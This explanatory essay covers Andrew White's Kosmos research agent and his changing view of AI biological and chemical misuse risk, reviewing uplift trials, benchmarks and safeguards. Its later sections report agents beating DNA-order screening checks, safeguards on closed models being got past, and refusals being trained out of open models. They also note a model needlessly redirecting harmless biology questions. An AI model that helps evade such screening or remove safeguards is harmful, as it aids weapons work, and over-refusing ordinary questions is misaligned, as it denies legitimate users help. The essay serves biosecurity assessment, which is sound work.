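Robin could take in only a limited amount of information at once. In *Announcing Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) presented its successor as a way to overcome that limit. Kosmos keeps a world model, a store of distilled findings that it updates as it works and uses to choose its next steps. White compares the world model to a shared code repository, which holds the current result of many people's changes so that nobody has to reread each one. The world model is also supposed to predict the results of experiments. White would not explain how it works, so outsiders have to judge Kosmos by its results.

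The first attempts failed because they relied on the literature alone, so the agent could not test its ideas and get unexpected results. Ludovico Mitchener, a FutureHouse researcher, kept working after his colleagues had paused, and got it to work by adding data analysis. Kosmos could then form a hypothesis, test it on a dataset and revise its world model. Berkowitz reports in *Edison Scientific Kosmos Accelerating Six Months of Science in a Single Day* that Kosmos can read about 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code in a single run. The "six months" in the title comes from estimates by early users.

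Scientists who checked statements from Kosmos's reports judged 79.4% of them accurate. The errors were concentrated in interpretation, and reviewers agreed with only a little over half of the statements about what a result meant. Kosmos might call a finding exciting and new when a specialist found it dull or disagreed with the interpretation. These errors matter because Kosmos's interpretation of a result determines what it investigates next. When Latent Space asked about the figure for interpretation, White first replied that 50% is good for a laboratory experiment, which usually has more than two possible outcomes. He then explained that the figure measures agreement with reviewers, not how often experiments succeed.

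Edison also reported seven discoveries, in fields including neuroscience, materials science and genetics. Outside research groups supplied the experimental data. In three cases, Kosmos reproduced findings that the groups had made but not yet published. White counts the other four as new. The three reproductions are the better test because the groups already knew the answers and Kosmos could not have read them.

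Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos. In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) recall that the original would work for days on any prompt, and once answered a question about taking two allergy tablets with a complex model of how the body processes the drug. The new version talks with the user and writes its own code, which replaces most of the special-purpose tools that ChemCrow and PaperQA depended on. In a more recent project, Edison staff directed Kosmos in developing a model that reads drawings of molecules, including those in patents.

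### Does Kosmos meet the definition?

In his April 2026 slides, White gives Kosmos as the example of an AI Scientist. FutureHouse, on a page that also promotes Kosmos, states that no system has fully met White's definition, "including ours". The slides use a looser standard, under which an AI Scientist works autonomously for a long time, can carry out experiments and makes new discoveries. Kosmos comes close to meeting that standard if analysing a dataset counts as an experiment. It falls short of the stricter definition because people had already chosen and performed the measurements used in its reported discoveries, so FutureHouse's page is more accurate than the slides.

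Other groups have come closer in some respects. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that generated a machine-learning paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. The system's experiments were computer programs, so it needed no laboratory. Workshops also generally accept papers more readily than the main conference does. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that a robotic laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden identified questions about yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the results with little human help.

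### Measurement, taste and intelligence

White doubts that smarter models would speed up biology much. He told Latent Space that the best guesser of experimental results is hardly better than someone in the top quarter, because living things are too complicated to predict by reasoning. He estimates that simulating one human cell atom by atom for a day would take 10³⁸ calculations, which he does not expect to be possible until 2074. Even a far better model would therefore propose only a slightly better first experiment, which somebody would still have to run. He thinks the bottleneck now is often something as mundane as knowing how long a reagent takes to arrive.

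In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) argues that generating huge numbers of proposed solutions is useful in mathematics because a program can check each one at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and they often answer only part of the question.

The other limit White sees is taste, the sense of which results are worth having. FutureHouse tried to teach taste by asking people to choose between hypotheses. These people responded to tone, the number of specific facts and whether the experiment looked feasible, but paid little attention to how much would change if the hypothesis were true. White now hopes to teach taste using later events, such as whether an experiment works or a user downloads a finding. Experimental results are a much better signal than downloads, which also reflect human preferences and could carry the same bias.

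Recent results support only part of his argument. In BixBench3, the agents had all the data they needed and the best still scored below half, so something other than measurement limited them. Edison's experience also suggests that better models matter. White and colleagues write that the company could stop building special-purpose tools because language models had become good enough at writing code. The rebuilt Kosmos still calls a separate service to work out how a protein folds, however.

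White told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that computational methods can only raise the hit rate or cut the number of experiments. A large enough rise in the hit rate would still speed up biology research, especially where tests are quick, such as checking whether a protein binds. For a drug like ripasudil, the decisive test is a trial in patients, and a better model can't shorten the time their disease takes to progress.

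## How White's view of misuse risk changed, 2024 to 2026

White continued to test OpenAI's models for misuse while building research agents at FutureHouse. In 2024 he tested o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Standard benchmarks for dangerous knowledge existed by then, so he focused on more exploratory tests. Late that year, he told The Cognitive Revolution that o1 came close to completing some ambitious tasks but got stuck on a key step. He said it was not yet capable enough in chemistry but was "very close" in biology, especially at supporting work such as planning how to clone DNA. He expected OpenAI's next release to be able to plan chemical syntheses and laboratory protocols.

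White thought the models' trouble with counting atoms and electrons was holding them back in chemistry. He expected a sudden jump in ability once a model could count reliably, because it would no longer need tools to handle molecules.

He had also not had the chance to run o1 many times and take the most common answer, which can remove occasional mistakes. If a model gets a difficult step right in 60% of independent attempts, more than half of 32 attempts will be right about 84% of the time. But if the model makes the same mistake in 60% of attempts, taking the most common answer makes that mistake more likely. White did not find out which kind of error had stopped o1, and he did not describe the tasks in the interview, so his judgement that o1 was close is hard to check.

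### From research benchmark to hazard test

White also pointed to o1's score on ProtocolQA, which he said was above human level. ProtocolQA is part of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. Test-takers read a published laboratory procedure with a serious error inserted and a description of the failed result, then say how to fix the procedure. FutureHouse wanted to know whether AI could help biologists, but the same help would be useful to someone trying to make a pathogen, so developers adopted ProtocolQA as a test of hazardous ability.

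OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company turned 108 of ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which are harder and more realistic. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology research, scored 63.2% on a private test of laboratory work, up from 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI lists that result as a benefit. A few pages later, it lists ProtocolQA among its tests for severe harm, although both tests cover troubleshooting.

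Because ProtocolQA uses published procedures, a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI also uses TroubleshootingBench, for which PhD scientists wrote up 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that are not online. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets the warning level at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for questions it refused. OpenAI is considering retiring the test because models may be close to the highest score the test can usefully measure. Astra is thus better than most experts at diagnosing a failed experiment from a written account, but this is only part of laboratory work.

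### White's account in January 2026

White gave Latent Space a fuller account of CBRN risk in January 2026. He said the big question a few years earlier had been how much weapons work was intellectually bottlenecked, meaning held back by missing knowledge or reasoning rather than by materials, equipment or labour. His answer for the models of 2023 was very little. He said anyone could already look up how to make many dangerous compounds, and scientists already knew which parts of the body most biological weapons affect. Nuclear weapons work, for example, consists largely of moving and processing material, he said.

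White took tacit knowledge more seriously, meaning the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. He said several groups had tested whether models could supply it, and developers had made their models refuse or filter requests for it. He still saw some risk, and said people were watching open models, which users can run on their own computers without the developer's filters. But he had not seen much evidence that AI had greatly sped up weapons work in practice.

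White was more concerned about what he called a second wave. He said models could soon help someone troubleshoot an experiment as it happened, and they could do more of the computational work. In his view, this made some scenarios realistic that had seemed far-fetched two years earlier. He did not say which ones and admitted being vague.

He also said that a language model can help with ordinary logistics, such as finding a supplier, estimating a price or getting through a company's customer checks faster. He compared this with email, which also makes specialised equipment easier to order, and thought that AI safety researchers overlooked such effects. He said the US government was taking a slower and less intensive look at safety. Asked whether people should spend more time on the problem, he said his opinion was not fully formed. He sometimes worried that too little was being done and sometimes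 thought there was plenty of time.

White therefore thinks the first fears have largely not come true, but he does not say the risk in general is overstated. He also describes 2023 more calmly than he did that year, when he warned of a "significant risk" that already existed.

### What the early models added

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested White's point about early models in a study of 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone completed five written research tasks, which together covered the process from first idea to release. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Specialists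 marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, although a study of this size could detect only very large effects. OpenAI noticed that participants found detailed protocols for dangerous agents online more easily than it expected, which supports White's claim that much of the information was already public. But GPT-4 had no tools in this study. White's alarm in late 2022 came from connecting the model to tools, so the result doesn't show whether that alarm was justified.

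*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this study and three others. RAND, a research institute, compared the plans of 45 people and found no significant benefit from language models. An earlier study reached an alarming conclusion but did not compare the models with the internet. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without publishing enough detail to judge that result.

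Peppin and colleagues concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk. They treated information as only one step toward an attack, as White and his co-authors had in their 2023 chain model. Their conclusion is weaker evidence about current systems because the newest model named in the studies they reviewed was more than a year old when the review appeared. Peppin and several co-authors also worked for companies that develop language models.

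### Novices in a real laboratory

Until 2026, most studies of uplift had asked people to write plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

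Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This fits White's remark, made a few weeks before the results came out, that he had not seen much evidence of acceleration in practice. But the trial's designers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and with so few successes they could easily have missed a real effect. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

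There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 stages. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and people who used them more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

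Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting all the help available. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two trials and suggests that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

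Developers still rely on written plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial that tested whether novices could write a better plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with Beam than with Kimi K3, an existing model. The participants did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. Comparing two models measures only what the new one adds, so even a large trial that found no difference would not show that either was safe.

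### Skilled users and agents

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks the field has concentrated too much on novices. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the podcast 80,000 Hours, also in January 2026, he argued that AI most helps people with moderate skill, because beginners may fail whatever advice they get and leading specialists may not need any. He described Anthropic trials in which biologists with PhDs gained little from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but a meaningful amount from Claude 4 Opus. With Claude 4.5 Opus, they came close to the company's threshold for critical concern. If Moulange is right, White may have seen little evidence of acceleration partly because researchers had mostly tested novices.

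Evidence also supports White's concern about troubleshooting. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has questions about why a virology experiment went wrong, often with a photograph. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. According to Moulange, the experts averaged 22% and the best models about 45%. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57.8%, excluding questions it refused, and that this was the highest score SecureBio had seen.

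Agents can now do some of the computational work as well. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and getting past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous DNA orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. A real robot running scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The agents did worse on a task that required new reasoning than on those that drew on published methods.

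Predicting how an altered protein or virus will behave is harder, and OpenAI treats it as a sign of more serious risk. It asked Astra to predict the results of experiments, most of them unpublished. In one test, on mutations in a human protein, Astra scored 0.40, below the warning level of 0.60. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Astra also scored below the warning level in the other three tests of this kind, and in one of them it did no better than its predecessor. OpenAI describes most of these warning levels as preliminary, but the results suggest that the most dangerous kind of design work is still difficult for general models.

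An agent can make up for some of that weakness by calling specialised programs. SecureBio found that Astra could rebuild biological AI models from published papers and reach 83% of their reported performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. White told Latent Space that an internal version of Kosmos, his company's agent, could use Boltz, a program that predicts protein structures, and that companies sell access to similar tools that users can connect to other agents.

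### Can a model teach tacit knowledge?

White may be too calm about the present risk if a model can teach laboratory skill. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises a 2025 paper in which Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, of RAND, argue that tacit knowledge is not a reliable barrier to misuse. They break this knowledge down into smaller abilities, many of which a model could explain in words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but learned difficult chemistry from the internet and built a bomb. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory methods used with animal viruses.

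Breivik's case is evidence that a determined amateur can learn such skills. But he learned them without a language model, so his case does not show how much a model would help. The comparison with virology is also hard to reconcile with the results of Hong and colleagues. About 19 in 20 of their participants failed the core tasks even with a stocked laboratory, though they were probably much less motivated than Breivik.

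SecureBio's work provides more direct support. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as head of its AI group, Donoughe reports that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into a usable form. He therefore thinks expert tacit knowledge matters less than many people believe, though he leaves open how much of it is truly impossible to write down. His successor, Jasper Götting, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call knowledge tacit because they cannot hold all the pieces in mind without years of experience. A language model can combine those pieces without that experience. Manual skill is different, and Moulange acknowledges that the virology test cannot measure how well someone handles a pipette.

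### Materials, access and organisation

The strongest argument for White's calmer view is that attackers lack much more than advice. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They said biological weapons are hard to make and control, so people who want to cause harm usually have easier options. She counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

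Two specialists estimated for Olvera how many people in American academia could misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000, and Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed about how difficult one late step is, and about whether someone could use a laboratory at night for a long time without colleagues noticing. An AI that gives good advice could greatly enlarge the group if technical difficulty keeps it small, but would do much less for people who have no unsupervised access to a laboratory.

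Forecasters also expect a large gain in skill to produce a smaller rise in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from language models, human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely. There have been too few attacks to check this judgement against data. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University, told Transformer that the small number of cases also makes it hard to know whether knowledge is the barrier.

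If organisation is a major barrier, White's comparison with email may be too dismissive. According to Transformer, Aum Shinrikyo made sarin but did not work out how to release it effectively. Hailey Wingo, a researcher at the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, worries that AI could help with this kind of planning, and thinks such help could be a bigger near-term risk than weapon design. Most developers' tests cover the design and production of a pathogen, so they would miss much of this help.

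### Current safeguards

White said developers had put refusals and filters into practice, and developers have since expanded these protections. In 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product would meaningfully help a novice. It also treats all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as High. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI relies mainly on controlling who gets access. It vets each organisation and monitors for misuse, but does not use automated monitors to block answers in real time. The model answers advanced biology questions, but OpenAI trained it to refuse requests that would help someone make a weapon.

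Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes certain biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Some harmless questions were also redirected, such as how to interpret laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. That figure reflects convenience for ordinary users and doesn't measure how well the system stops dangerous requests. Axios reported in June that Anthropic planned to lift some safeguards on a related model, Claude Mythos 5, but limit access to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers.

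Government controls on materials were weaker when White criticised the US approach. Transformer reported in February 2026 that no American rule required anyone to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Biden administration had planned a requirement for federally funded research, but President Trump rescinded the order behind it, and the deadline for a replacement passed without one. Two senators had introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

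Open models remain the hardest to safeguard. Moulange told Wiblin that expert testers at Britain's AI Security Institute now need hours, rather than minutes, to get past the safeguards on the best closed models. Simple further training can remove an open model's refusals. He thinks leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, an approach similar to the one White and his co-authors studied for chemical data in 2023. Moulange estimates that undoing this protection costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing. He expects the cost to fall about tenfold each year, to a few thousand dollars within two years.
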